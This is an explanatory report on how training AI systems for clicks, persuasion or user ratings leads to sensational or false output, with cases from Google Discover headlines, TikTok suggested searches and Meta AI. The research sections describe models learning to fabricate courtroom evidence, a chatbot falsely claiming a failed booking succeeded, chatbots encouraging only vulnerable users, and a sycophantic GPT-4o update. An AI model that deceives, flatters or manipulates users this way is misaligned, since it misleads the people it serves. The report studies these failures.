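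In this simulation, training for an audience increased charged language more reliably than factual errors. In the election task, the judge found more populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken", in all eight combinations, with increases of 6% to 25%. For Qwen with rejection fine-tuning and the original audience, the share of statements with such language rose from 26.7% to 30.0%. In one example, the untrained model's statement described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions had the candidate opposing the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Rasmussen and colleagues similarly found that negativity about an out-group raised clicks most in Upworthy's tests.

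### Would real readers choose the same posts?

El and Zou tested their simulation on real people only for sales pitches. They recruited 40 people, dropped two who failed attention checks, and showed each of the rest about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained model and one from the trained model. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% the simulation predicted. The published significance test somewhat overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 choices as independent, though they come from 38 people and 49 products.

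The match is encouraging, but nobody tested the social media posts this way, and the buyers didn't judge whether the descriptions were true. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product information didn't mention silicone. A shopper reading only the description couldn't know that and might reasonably prefer the more specific text.

El and Zou hope that real readers of news would be harder to fool than simulated ones, because they can use what they already know to penalise made-up claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Its experiments found no detectable difference between how well standard models argued people into conspiracy theories and out of them. Arguments for the conspiracies were less persuasive only when the models had to stick to the truth, which suggests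 that people didn't reliably see through invented evidence. But the experiments measured belief after a conversation, and someone scrolling through posts may react differently.

Some of the gains could also come from GPT-4o-mini's own preferences, as El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style. When they trained GPT-4o-mini as the writer, training with text feedback slightly lowered its win rate with the original audience on the social media task. OpenAI's training service rejected their election task as unsafe but accepted the one for social media engagement.

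### A simulated courtroom

The closest follow-up so far is about persuasion, which is a different goal from engagement. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a claim that wasn't on the list counted as fabricated. This test covers inventions of every kind, while El and Zou's covered only numbers.

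A larger Qwen model played the juror. After each of three rounds it stated its belief μ, the probability that it would convict, and the prosecutor's reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × (format score)

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start, μ₃ is its belief after the last round, and the format score rewards answers laid out as instructed. Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so the prosecutor kept trying new arguments and learning from their scores, while El and Zou's models only imitated winning posts.

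A stubborn juror started with a 0.1 probability of voting to convict. The smaller prosecutor raised that probability by 0.49 before training and by 0.86, out of a possible 0.9, after 100 training steps. Its fabricated claims increased from about one per case to more than six. Nearly every case then contained some false information, compared with 73% after training with a neutral juror. The trained models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't trained in, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

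Wei and colleagues then looked at which tactics accompanied the largest changes in belief, adjusting for the prompt and the strength of the case. False information and misrepresentation ranked near the top, but so did some legitimate tactics such as logical argument, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. The model that played the juror also counted the fabrications, so any of its blind spots would affect both the training and the measurement.

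One case was the murder of Thomas Millwood in 1804. The evidence included a rumour that a ghost was haunting Hammersmith and a warning to Millwood about his white clothes. In the published example, the model invented the claim that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night. The claim is undramatic, but it helps the prosecution, and the model was rewarded for whatever moved the juror. A headline model trained on clicks would be under pressure to invent whatever gets clicks. Those inventions could be dramatic, but a price or a celebrity's name might work just as well.

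Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. The models got worse at recognising the same fabrications as training went on, and did worse when asked in the middle of an argument than when asked the question on its own. So some of the fabrication was probably ordinary hallucination rather than lying. But a model trained to spot fabrications almost perfectly still used misleading and coercive tactics nearly as often. Deducting points for those tactics cut them by more than half, although coercion fell more than falsehood did. A company therefore can't assume that a model that can detect false headlines will stop writing them.

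### Rewards for pleasing the user

Unlike a click, a thumbs-up comes after the user has read the answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a chatbot trains on such ratings, using language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to favor replies that got a thumbs-up and avoid those that got a thumbs-down, then had the new version talk to more users.

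In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Training on feedback clearly produced a false statement here, but the statement was good news rather than something alarming, because ratings encourage whatever people like to hear.

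Filtering the training data helped only partly. When another model removed harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. A company that screens headlines only for false statements could similarly end up with headlines that mislead without stating anything false.

In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and only some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when those users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. General tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change. Nextdoor's email system couldn't have targeted people this way, since everyone who got an email about a post got the same subject line. Suggested questions that depend on a user's profile could, and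 a few people might then see many false premises even if the average rate was low.

Williams and colleagues had no real users, but they cited a 2024 study as evidence that the effect extends to humans. In that study, models trained on human ratings appeared to get better at convincing people of wrong answers. That support has since weakened. Carroll, who had co-led the work with Williams, reported with Chandna and Fluri in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the 2024 study's training setup had major bugs. When they corrected the bugs in one of its experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

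### The GPT-4o update

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 involved real users. It changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI later explained that it had already been using several reward signals, and that the primary one had been holding sycophancy in check. It believes that adding a signal based on thumbs ratings and making other changes together weakened the primary signal, though each change had looked good separately. Thumbs ratings are often useful, OpenAI says, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But they can also favour agreeable answers, which probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

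A new reward signal can make a model more flattering just by diluting an old one, even if nobody rewards flattery on purpose or removes a safeguard. This differs from a model learning to invent claims. The same dilution could happen to an AI headline writer if its developers added a reward for clicks to an existing reward for accuracy without checking how the balance between them had changed.

The flattery itself is less relevant, because it responds to what users have just said by telling them they are right, clever or justified. A sensational headline has to attract strangers, usually by telling them something they didn't know. The updated GPT-4o sometimes fuelled anger, but the users were already angry. A flattering reply can also be factually accurate, and OpenAI hasn't reported whether the update made false statements more common.

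OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company was developing tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them mostly to track progress, not to decide whether a model could launch. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

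## Google's AI headlines in Discover and Search

Google kept the AI headlines in its Discover feed after journalists showed that some were false, saying that the feature "performs well for user satisfaction". It hasn't explained how it measures satisfaction, so the case is better evidence of how AI headlines go wrong than of whether the pursuit of clicks causes the errors.

### From experiment to feature

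Discover is a personalised news feed in the Google app and on the home screens of many Android phones. Google began testing AI summaries there in mid-2025, according to 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a 'feature' because they 'perform well'*.

The technology site The Verge reported on 2 December 2025 that Google's AI was also writing headlines. *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* (Hollister, 2025) described headlines of about four words, each next to the publisher's name, on stories from The Verge and its competitors. Readers saw a notice that something was "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" only if they tapped "See more". A Google spokesperson called this "a small UI [user interface] experiment for a subset of Discover users" and said the new design changed the placement of existing headlines to make topics easier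 to digest.

Seven weeks later, Google was calling the AI headlines a feature. In *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, Hollister (2026) reports that the headlines were no longer limited to about four words, and that he was seeing fewer egregious ones, partly because the feed now mixed in ordinary stories. He also received some AI headlines as phone notifications, which opened a summary by Google's chatbot, Gemini.

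In March 2026, AI-rewritten headlines appeared in Google's ordinary search results. According to The Verge's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines*, Google called this a "small" and "narrow" experiment but wouldn't say how small. Google also said that any feature it launched based on the test would not use a generative model, but it didn't explain how it would write the titles instead. In Germany, heise online checked two of the affected articles and found that both had their original headlines, according to its *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026). By April, Google had no plans to roll out the Search feature but expected to run similar experiments, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

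The Discover feature has lasted longer. In June 2026, Google listed "AI Overviews in Discover", apparently the same feature under a new name, among its AI products.

### Ten headlines compared

The ratings below are judgement calls, based on how each headline would strike someone who hadn't read the article. The last two examples come from Search and the rest from Discover.

| AI headline | Publisher's headline or story, in brief | Accuracy | Drama, compared with the original | Negativity, compared with the original |
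|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam Machine price revealed | Valve's gaming computer looks like a console, but don't expect a console's price | False | More | Less |
| US reverses foreign drone ban | An explainer telling readers that the ban still stands | False | More | Less |
| BG3 players exploit children | Players of the video game Baldur's Gate 3 build an army of child characters | Misleading | More | More |
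| AMD GPU tops Nvidia | An AMD graphics card outsells a whole Nvidia series at one German retailer | Misleading | More | Same |
| Origami model wins prize | A 14-year-old's winning origami can hold 10,000 times its own weight | Accurate | Less | Same |
| Hyundai, Kia gain share | The carmakers are "lapping the competition", with a record US market share | Accurate | Less | Same |
| Microsoft developers using AI | How Microsoft's developers are using AI | Accurate | Less | Same |
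| Lego Smart Play launches March 1 | An interactive 3D demo of Lego's Smart Brick | Accurate, but old news | Less | Same |
| "Cheat on everything" AI tool | A reviewer tried the tool, and it was no help with cheating | Misleading | Less | Less |
| Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again | Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible | Accurate, but vague | Same | Same |

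Four of the five false or misleading headlines are more dramatic than the originals, but only one is more negative. The Steam Machine headline replaced a warning about the price with news that gamers were waiting for, and the drone headline would have pleased anyone hoping to buy a foreign drone. The Verge's other examples are mixed too. "Qi2 slows older Pixels", on a story about wireless charging, was bad news for owners of those phones. But Discover also showed headlines announcing a 1080p streaming mode for Sony's PlayStation Portal and the arrival of a new handheld console. The Portal was actually getting a higher bitrate, and the console had been on sale since 2024.

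To people who don't play the game, the headline about children reads like an accusation of child abuse. A player might have read it correctly, because "BG3" is the usual abbreviation for the game and gamers use "exploit" to mean taking advantage of a quirk in the rules. Discover is personalised, so many of the people who saw the headline may have been players.

Some mistakes had no obvious appeal to readers. One item described a 3D display technology from Leia but linked to a story about a different company, Visual Semiconductor. Few readers would be more likely to click on a story about one company than the other, so this was probably ordinary confabulation.

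### Why the examples give no error rate

Journalists published these headlines because they were striking, and most easily spotted false ones on stories they knew or had written. False headlines about dull subjects would have attracted less notice. That alone could produce the link between falsehood and drama in the table, even if the AI made just as many dull mistakes.

It's also unclear how many headlines they saw. If one reader saw 40 AI headlines a day in the 52 days between Hollister's first two reports, ten false ones would be about 0.5% of the total. At four a day, ten would be nearly 5%. Both daily figures are hypothetical, and Google has published no real ones. Hollister's feed was also personalised, with a lot of news about games and gadgets, so even a careful count of his headlines might not apply to someone who reads about health or politics.

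The examples do establish that false headlines reached users repeatedly, including after Google knew about the problem.

### What shortening explains

Cutting a headline to four words can remove the words that made it true. "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" left out that the comparison covered one German retailer's sales in a single week. The Search headline about the cheating tool was part of the original headline without the reviewer's verdict, which made it sound a bit like an endorsement. Both mistakes could happen even in a system that wasn't designed to attract clicks.

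Shortening doesn't fully explain these errors, though. The AI added the word "revealed" to Ars Technica's headline about the Steam Machine. On 26 December Discover showed "Steam Machine price & HDMI details emerge", which was longer and still false. "US keeps foreign drone ban" would have been just as short as the version Google showed.

The drone headline may have a different explanation. The Commerce Department had dropped its own proposed restrictions because it considered them redundant after another agency acted. PCMag's article warned that other outlets had run misleading headlines about that decision. Google says its overview headlines reflect information from a range of sites. If so, the AI may have picked up the mistake from those outlets and attached it to the article that corrected them. Checking the headline against PCMag's text would have caught the mistake, but checking it against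 all the sources together might not have.

### Do clicks count as satisfaction?

Google could measure user satisfaction by surveying readers, counting complaints, or looking at clicks and return visits. It didn't say which in its January statement to The Verge, and it declined an interview. In the same sentence that mentioned satisfaction, Google said it was still experimenting with the interface "to help people click through and explore content on the web". For the Search test, it named "facilitating engagement with web content" as a goal. So Google openly wants clicks from at least some of this work, but that doesn't establish that it judged the Discover headlines by clicks.

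In its June announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google wrote that people using its AI search features were "more satisfied with Search, and they are searching more often". It didn't say how it had measured satisfaction there either.

The move from experiment to feature resembles the A/B-test route described at the start, but it doesn't show that clicks favoured false headlines. A test of Discover with and without the feature would have measured the response to the whole package, which also included a summary, an image and links to related stories. The package could have won because people liked the summaries, despite its headlines. To test the effect of false headlines in particular, Google would have had to compare versions of the headline generator that differed in how often they made things up, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

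A good summary might even reduce clicks on the article, which Google could reasonably count as satisfaction and publishers would count as a loss.

The dull headlines are some evidence that the generator wasn't tuned heavily for clicks. If it had been, it would probably have kept the mentions of the teenager and "10,000 times" in the origami headline, since specific numbers drew clicks at Kuaishou. It would also have been unlikely to write "Schedule 1 farming backup", which means nothing to most people. But vague headlines sometimes beat specific ones in Upworthy's tests, so a line like "AI tag debate heats" might draw more clicks than its quality merits. Extreme shortening and ordinary confabulation could account for nearly all the published examples, though clicks may still be part of why Google kept the feature.

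### Google's rules against clickbait

Google tells publishers who want to appear in Discover not to attract clicks with misleading or exaggerated details in a title, or by withholding information readers need to understand what a story is about. It also warns them against appealing to outrage or morbid curiosity. The Decoder argues that Google's AI headlines break these rules. If a publisher had written them, "Steam Machine price revealed" would clearly break the rules, and the headline about children would probably break the one on outrage.

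The accurate AI headlines mostly comply with the rules, and a few may follow them better than the originals. "Hyundai, Kia gain share" describes a sales report more plainly than a headline about "lapping the competition". An AI that reliably wrote headlines like that would make Discover less sensational, though publishers might object.

In February 2026, shortly after defending its AI headlines, Google announced an update to Discover's ranking (2026) meant to reduce sensational content and clickbait. Publishers' own clickbait had been getting through. In January, Discover showed a Screen Rant headline, unaltered by the AI, about a free download of the game Star Wars Outlaws. Readers had to get halfway through the article to learn that there was only one copy, which only a UK resident could win.

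Google now asks other sites to check AI text more carefully than it has publicly promised to check its own. *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's guidance tells sites to manually fact-check AI-generated content, including titles, before publishing it. In its statements to The Verge, Google didn't say that anyone checks its AI headlines in Discover before users see them.

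### Whose headline is it?

Google's main defence is that the headline belongs to an AI overview of a topic that several sites have covered, and isn't a rewrite of anyone's headline. It says the feature helps people explore such topics. This would explain why a headline can differ from any one article. It is also reasonable to want a neutral title for a group of stories, since no single publisher wrote a headline for all of them.

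The design weakens this defence because, as CJR points out, the items look like ordinary headlines and often link to just one story. They also used the publisher's image. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) makes the same complaint and warns that readers may blame the publisher for a misleading title. Jim Fisher, who wrote PCMag's drone article, told Hollister that Google should use the headline a human wrote or one of the summaries that publications already supply to search engines.

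For Search, Google says it has adjusted titles automatically for many years, and that the test was meant to match a page's title to the user's search. That can be useful when a title is too long or doesn't mention the relevant part of a page. Hollister replies that the earlier changes mostly shortened a headline or replaced it with another by the same publisher. He describes the Copilot headline as made up "out of whole cloth", but Google told CJR that its model had generated it from text on the page. Both could be right, because a model can build a new headline from words the writer used elsewhere.

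The publishers have their own reasons to criticize Google. The Verge's parent company is suing Google over its advertising business, and many news sites fear losing visitors to Google's AI summaries. Anyone could check whether the drone headline was false by reading PCMag's article, but these interests may have influenced which headlines journalists chose to publish and how readily they called the results clickbait.

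### Opting out without click data

In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December to comply, with three more months to offer the control for individual pages, and forbids Google to rank publishers lower elsewhere in Search for opting out. Google began testing a control in Britain in June, and Schwartz's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (2026) reported around the start of September that it was available worldwide. The control also covers the AI features in Discover.

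Google includes sites in its AI features unless they opt out, and sites that opt out get no traffic from those features. A publisher can therefore keep its name off a false headline by opting out, but it can't correct the headline, and the AI could still produce the same false claim from other sites' articles.

According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)*, publishers can also see how many times users saw links to their site in Discover's AI features, broken down by page, country and date. The report doesn't include clicks or the headlines that the AI wrote. PCMag could find out how often its drone article appeared. Google presumably also has data on how often the article appeared as "US reverses foreign drone ban" and whether that version drew more people than an accurate one, but PCMag can't get either figure from the report.

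Future versions of Discover may be harder to check. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* on an internal roadmap for an AI-driven feed that could tell people about events no one has covered. Hollister could show that the drone headline was false because the linked article contradicted it, but there would be no such article for an event no one else had written about.

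## Suggested searches about people on TikTok and Meta

Readers could check Discover's headlines against the linked articles, but TikTok's suggested searches often have no source to check. These are phrases that appear under a video or at the top of its comments, and tapping one opens a page of videos about it. Lindsay writes in *TikTok’s suggested search problem* that she began noticing them near the end of 2022. Under a video about crocheting, TikTok might suggest "crochet projects for beginners". Under popular creators' videos, it often suggested searches about their private lives, and some of these implied things that had never happened.

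### Invented illnesses and possible break-ups

In early 2023 Jen Hamilton, a labour and delivery nurse, posted a video about an exhausting shift. TikTok displayed the suggested search "Elyse Myers pregnancy loss" under it. Myers, a creator with over six million followers, had recently announced her pregnancy. She hadn't lost the baby, and the video had nothing to do with her. Viewers thought the phrase was news they had missed, and Hamilton had to ask them not to question Myers about it. Myers wrote in the comments, "Baby is healthy!"

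The Washington Post reported that TikTok had put the suggested search "Landon Romano HIV" under a video by Romano, a gay creator who doesn't have HIV. He repeatedly tried to contact TikTok, got no reply, and complained in a public video that the suggestion was defamatory. Centennial World's *The TikTok Search Bar* (2023) reported that another creator, Anna Paul, found "anna paul being rude to fans" under a friendly video about her. She said she had never been rude to a fan.

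Not every dramatic suggestion was false. TikTok suggested "Joe and Niamh break up" on every video by a couple who had mostly stopped appearing together, and Lindsay didn't know whether they had split up. Business Insider's *Why TikTok's suggested search terms are spreading influencer drama* (2024) describes a comedy video that carried the suggestion "christian vierling rehab". Vierling had spoken publicly about his rehabilitation, so the phrase was accurate but unrelated to the joke. Some unrelated suggestions weren't dramatic. In *Is TikTok’s search bar creating more drama?*, Schroeder mentions a man who filmed himself in an emergency room, thinking he was going to die, and got the suggestion "curly hair routine".

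Creators have far more reason to publicise a suggested search about HIV than one about hair, so these cases can't show how often TikTok's suggestions were false or whether the false ones were usually negative.

### Where TikTok's phrases come from

A TikTok spokesperson told Business Insider that an algorithm chooses the suggested search phrases by relevance and engagement. It uses AI to identify conversations around a video, for instance by scanning the comments or looking at what people search for after watching. It is unclear from the spokesperson's published explanation whether "engagement" means taps on the suggestion itself, which would mean the feature is tuned for clicks, or likes on the comments that a phrase came from.

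Users can make TikTok suggest a search phrase under unrelated videos just by posting comments. Annabell, Gorwa and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok Search Recommendations*, describe how users flooded entertainment videos with comments about two Palestinian journalists during the 2024 Super Bowl, until TikTok began suggesting "Bisan and Motaz NFL". The commenters wanted to draw attention to the journalists' accounts, but people could spread a rumour the same way.

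Romano was sure that TikTok had invented the rumour about him. "No one made a video about this, no one commented about this before," he told the Post. But he couldn't see what other people had typed into the search bar. A few viewers may have searched for his name and HIV out of prejudice or curiosity. If so, TikTok didn't make up the words, but it turned a few private searches into a label that his whole audience could see.

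TikTok told Business Insider that it had safeguards against harmful suggestions and that users could report bad ones. It also said creators could make a phrase less likely to appear by blocking its keywords in their comments, but this requires the creator to guess the rumour in advance. Joel Bervell, another creator, said he couldn't see the suggestions on his own videos without using a different account.

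### What has changed since 2023

TikTok acknowledged the problem to the Post and removed several suggestions the newspaper had flagged, but removing a phrase didn't always help much. By the time Schroeder wrote, the suggestion on Hamilton's video was just "elyse myers", but the one on a video of the singer Bebe Rexha had changed from "bebe rexha weight" to "bebe rexha old body".

Annabell and colleagues collected suggested searches from 110 videos by the ten most-followed Dutch influencers between January and July 2024. They chose the videos without regard to complaints, so this is better evidence than the press cases. Some suggestions were product names or languages a creator spoke, but many were speculation about relationships. On one day, 18 of the 23 suggestions on Nilab Kar's videos concerned her personal relationships, including "nilab kar and her ex", though the videos mentioned no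 partner. Annabell and colleagues didn't count how many suggestions implied something false.

They also found that users could report suggestions at the top of the comments but not those below the video, and couldn't turn off either kind. The public documentation barely explained how TikTok made the suggestions.

Adobe's *The truth about TikTok's suggested searches* (2026) indicates that TikTok was still using the suggestions in May 2026, and was also showing them to creators as a guide to what people search for. By then, TikTok's US app had new leadership. Allyn (2026) reported in January that it wasn't yet clear how this would affect the algorithm.

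### Spreading a claim without stating it

Linguists call the premise built into a question like "Why did Dana leave her husband?" a presupposition. They test for one by negating a sentence and checking what it still implies. For example, "Dana regrets leaving her husband" and "Dana doesn't regret leaving her husband" both imply that she left.

A loaded question is hard to answer for the same reason. Someone who replies "Because of money" or "I don't know why" accepts the premise that Dana left. To reject it, they have to say that Dana never left instead of answering the question. A filter that looks for false statements won't catch the question either.

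The question "Did Dana leave her husband?" doesn't presuppose that she did. But if an app shows it under Dana's video, viewers may reasonably assume that someone had a reason to ask.

Most of TikTok's suggestions work in this second way, since they aren't sentences. "Elyse Myers pregnancy loss", for example, asserts nothing. Viewers seem to have supplied the claim themselves, because they expected the phrase to explain why the nurse was upset. Even a name can lead viewers to infer a claim. When the creator Ian Paget posted a video of himself crying while eating a cinnamon roll, TikTok suggested the name of a man who was rumoured to be dating his ex. Paget said he was crying because the roll tasted so good, and complained that everyone now thought the video was about his ex.

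TikTok can keep suggesting an accusation after the person denies it. After a woman accused an unnamed model of being a kleptomaniac, in a video with more than 8.3 million views, TikTok's suggested searches linked the accusation to several models' names. One model denied it in a comment that got nine likes. Another posted a video explaining that she had never met the accuser, but TikTok still suggested her name with "klepto".

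### From "Bucha" to "Bucha fake"

Suggestions can also add a false premise to a search that had none. In September 2022, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, typed neutral terms into TikTok's search bar. Brewster, Arvanitis and colleagues (2022) report in *Beware the 'New Google'* that the first suggestion for "Bucha", a Ukrainian city where Russian forces had massacred civilians, was "Bucha fake". The first suggestion for "Uvalde", the Texas town where a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers, was "Uvalde tx conspiracy". "Climate change" brought up "climate change debunked".

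The analysts reinstalled the app and opened a new account for each search, so their own history can't explain the suggestions. Google's suggestions for "covid vaccine" included "walk-in covid vaccine" and "which covid vaccine is best", while TikTok's included "covid vaccine exposed" and "covid vaccine hiv".

Brewster and colleagues also counted how many of the top 20 videos for each of 27 searches made false or misleading claims, which allows a rough comparison. Seven searches simply named a topic, such as "mRNA vaccine" or "2020 election", and 16 of their 140 results (11%) were false or misleading. Five others closely matched phrases that TikTok had suggested ("Bucha fake", "Uvalde tx conspiracy", "January 6 Antifa", "COVID vaccine injury" and "COVID vaccine truths"), and 22 of their 100 results were false or misleading. The topics differ, which could account for some of the gap. But there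 was also a gap between two searches about the attack on the US Capitol, as "January 6" returned no such videos and "January 6 Antifa" returned three.

When a suggested search on TikTok had a false premise, the results often didn't correct it. Six of the top 20 videos for "Bucha fake" claimed that the massacre was fake or staged. On Google, almost all the top results for the same phrase were fact checks, which makes the false premise less damaging.

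NewsGuard asked TikTok why its search bar suggested misleading searches, and TikTok didn't answer. Brewster and colleagues published only striking examples of the suggestions, not how many neutral searches produced ordinary ones. A later study by AI Forensics, a nonprofit, and Interface, a think tank, measured how often suggestions steered users politically, not how often they were false. According to Net Influencer's *Researchers Uncover TikTok’s Role In Promoting Extremist Party To German Youth*, 25% of searches for particular German parties or politicians produced suggestions for other parties, mostly the far-right AfD.

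### How taps can look like demand

TikTok says it looks at what people search for after watching a video. Tapping a suggestion is also a search, so if TikTok counts those taps, a suggestion can create the searches that seem to justify it.

Suppose TikTok has two suggestions for a creator's videos and shows one of them to each of 10,000 viewers a day. One is about her recipes, and 3% of the people who see it tap it. The other is about a divorce that never happened, and 6% tap it. Each day, TikTok shows each suggestion in proportion to the taps it got the day before. The rule and all the numbers are invented.

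| Day | Times the divorce search is shown | Taps on the divorce search | Taps on the recipe search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 297 |
| 2 | 198 | 12 | 294 |
| 4 | 748 | 45 | 278 |
| 6 | 2,443 | 147 | 227 |
| 8 | 5,639 | 338 | 131 |

In a week, daily searches for the divorce rise from 6 to 338 because more people see the phrase. The share who tap it is still 6%, so viewers are no more curious than they were on the first day, but an employee who saw only the search counts would think that interest was soaring. Viewers who tap needn't believe the rumour either, since a tap to find out whether it is true counts the same as any other.

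This calculation applies the selection formula given earlier seven times with w = 2, which multiplies the odds of showing the rumour by 2⁷, or 128. If only 2% of viewers tapped the rumour, the same rule would reduce it to about six showings on day 8.

TikTok could break this loop by counting only searches that people type themselves. But a rumour that people have seen in a suggestion can also return through the comments ("wait, are they divorced?"), which TikTok scans for phrases too. The Post describes a longer route, in which people discuss a suggestion in Reddit gossip forums, Google picks up the discussion, and websites that depend on search traffic publish articles about it.

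TikTok also gives creators reasons to make videos about rumours. It shows them "content gap" topics, which are popular searches with few videos, and a new rumour fits that description well. A video's "search value" is also one of the four factors that determine TikTok's payments to eligible creators. A creator can therefore earn money from a video about the rumour, which also gives people who tap the suggested search something to watch.

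### Meta's question about a child

In September 2026 Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her daughters singing in the car. The girl's face was visible, but Robins hadn't given her name. When Robins returned to the video on Facebook, Meta's AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" She tapped it, and the answer named both of her daughters. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the AI seemed to have combined years of posts, mostly by relatives such as the girls' grandparents.

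More questions followed about the daughters' ages, and then "Where does Kalie Robins live?" According to Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026), Robins said the AI used old and new posts to work out where she lived and showed her a photo she believed she had deleted years before.

None of these questions had a false premise. There was a child in the car, and Robins complained that the AI knew too much about her. An accuracy check would have passed both the questions and the answers.

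Meta said the feature was meant to help people learn more about posts, and that its answers used only information the user could already see. If that's right, a stranger might have got a much less detailed answer than Robins, who presumably had access to her relatives' posts. Meta also said she shouldn't have received the prompts and that it had fixed the problem. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) quotes Meta's admission that it had "missed the mark".

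### Invented premises from Meta

Meta did offer prompts with invented premises in another product. Hart's *Meta made its own AI-generated clickbait news feed* describes a page in the Meta AI app that suggested stories in June 2026 and wrote them only when the user tapped. One card, shown to a colleague who likes watches, was titled "My fake Rolex experiment". Tapping it produced a first-person account of an experiment that apparently nobody had carried out. Another card was about a royal butler who had "settled" whether milk goes into the cup before the tea. That card had a little factual basis, as Hart traced it to a real former butler's appearance in a 2018 comedy series.

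These premises are teasing but hardly dark, and the Rolex story contains no accusation. After Hart asked about the page, Meta first said it was testing a feed of relevant tips and recommendations, then said later that day that it would withdraw the feed.

A harmful premise in a suggested question would be more serious if the chatbot accepted it. The Decoder reports that when testers entered the names of US politicians, Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several of them, along with investigations and outcomes. The testers supplied the names themselves, so these weren't suggested questions, but the results show that Meta's chatbot couldn't always be relied on to correct a question like "Why was the senator investigated?"

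Other Meta prompts were just odd. In the Falls Church Independent's *Adventures with Meta AI for Facebook*, a reviewer collected suggestions from his own feed. Drag racing came up repeatedly, and a picture of the postman from the sitcom *Seinfeld* prompted "How does the postal system work?" He picked silly examples, but it's hard to see why a system tuned heavily for clicks would have suggested them.

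### Copied phrases and written questions

Unlike a phrase copied from other users' searches, a question written by a language model doesn't need anyone to have typed it first. A model almost certainly wrote "Who's the child passenger?", because the question fits the scene in Robins's video so closely and she had only a few hundred followers at the time. Meta's AI could write such a question even for a video with no viewers.

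A system that copies users' searches is most likely to pick up rumours about famous people, since they have the most viewers who could start one. The Post found that TikTok's suggestions appeared mainly on popular videos and large accounts. A system that writes its own questions can write them about anybody, including people who have no audience to hear their denial.

TikTok blurs the distinction between phrases that users have searched and predictions made by the app. Crimmins, in *Is TikTok's suggested search function doing more harm than good?*, describes the suggestions as both. In its guidance for creators, TikTok says that it generates them with AI from a "variety of factors", but names only comments and later searches. Annabell and colleagues argue that blurring the distinction makes TikTok look like a neutral collector of its users' words and lets it avoid responsibility for choosing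 which ones to display.

| Product | Source of the wording | Stated aim | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's suggested searches | Comments, users' searches and AI, in unknown proportions | Relevance and engagement | Which engagement counts, and whether taps keep a suggestion in place |
| Meta AI's questions under posts | Probably a language model | Helping people learn more about a post | Whether Meta uses taps to train the model or choose questions |
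| Meta AI's story cards | A language model | Suggesting what is most relevant to the user | How Meta measured relevance |

TikTok has good reason to want people to tap suggested searches, because it sells advertising on its search pages. ByteDance, its parent company when these cases arose, has published the click-based method it used to train suggested questions for Cici, but that doesn't show that TikTok uses the same method. Kaz Mirza, a search marketing specialist, told the Post that TikTok seemed to choose "very outrageous" suggestions because people would click on them. He based this on what the app displayed.

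Popularity alone could produce much the same suggestions. If thousands of viewers search for whether a couple has split up, a system that repeats the most common searches will suggest the break-up, even if it never measures whether anyone taps the suggestion. TikTok could settle the matter by publishing how often people typed "Elyse Myers pregnancy loss" before it first appeared as a suggestion, and how often they tapped it afterwards.

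## False AI summaries where no click tuning is known

Tuning for taps may not be the cause of TikTok's rumours, or of dramatic falsehoods from several other AI features. Apple, Google and DuckDuckGo have all shown people summaries that falsely reported a shooting, a disgrace or a death. None of the three is known to use clicks to train or choose these summaries, and clicks would be an odd goal for Apple's.

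### Apple's merged notifications

In December 2024 some iPhones displayed an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, but he hadn't shot himself. Apple's AI had merged three BBC notifications into one. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reported that the other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. A few weeks earlier, a journalist had posted a screenshot of a similar alert, made from New York Times stories, that began "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, but nobody had arrested him.

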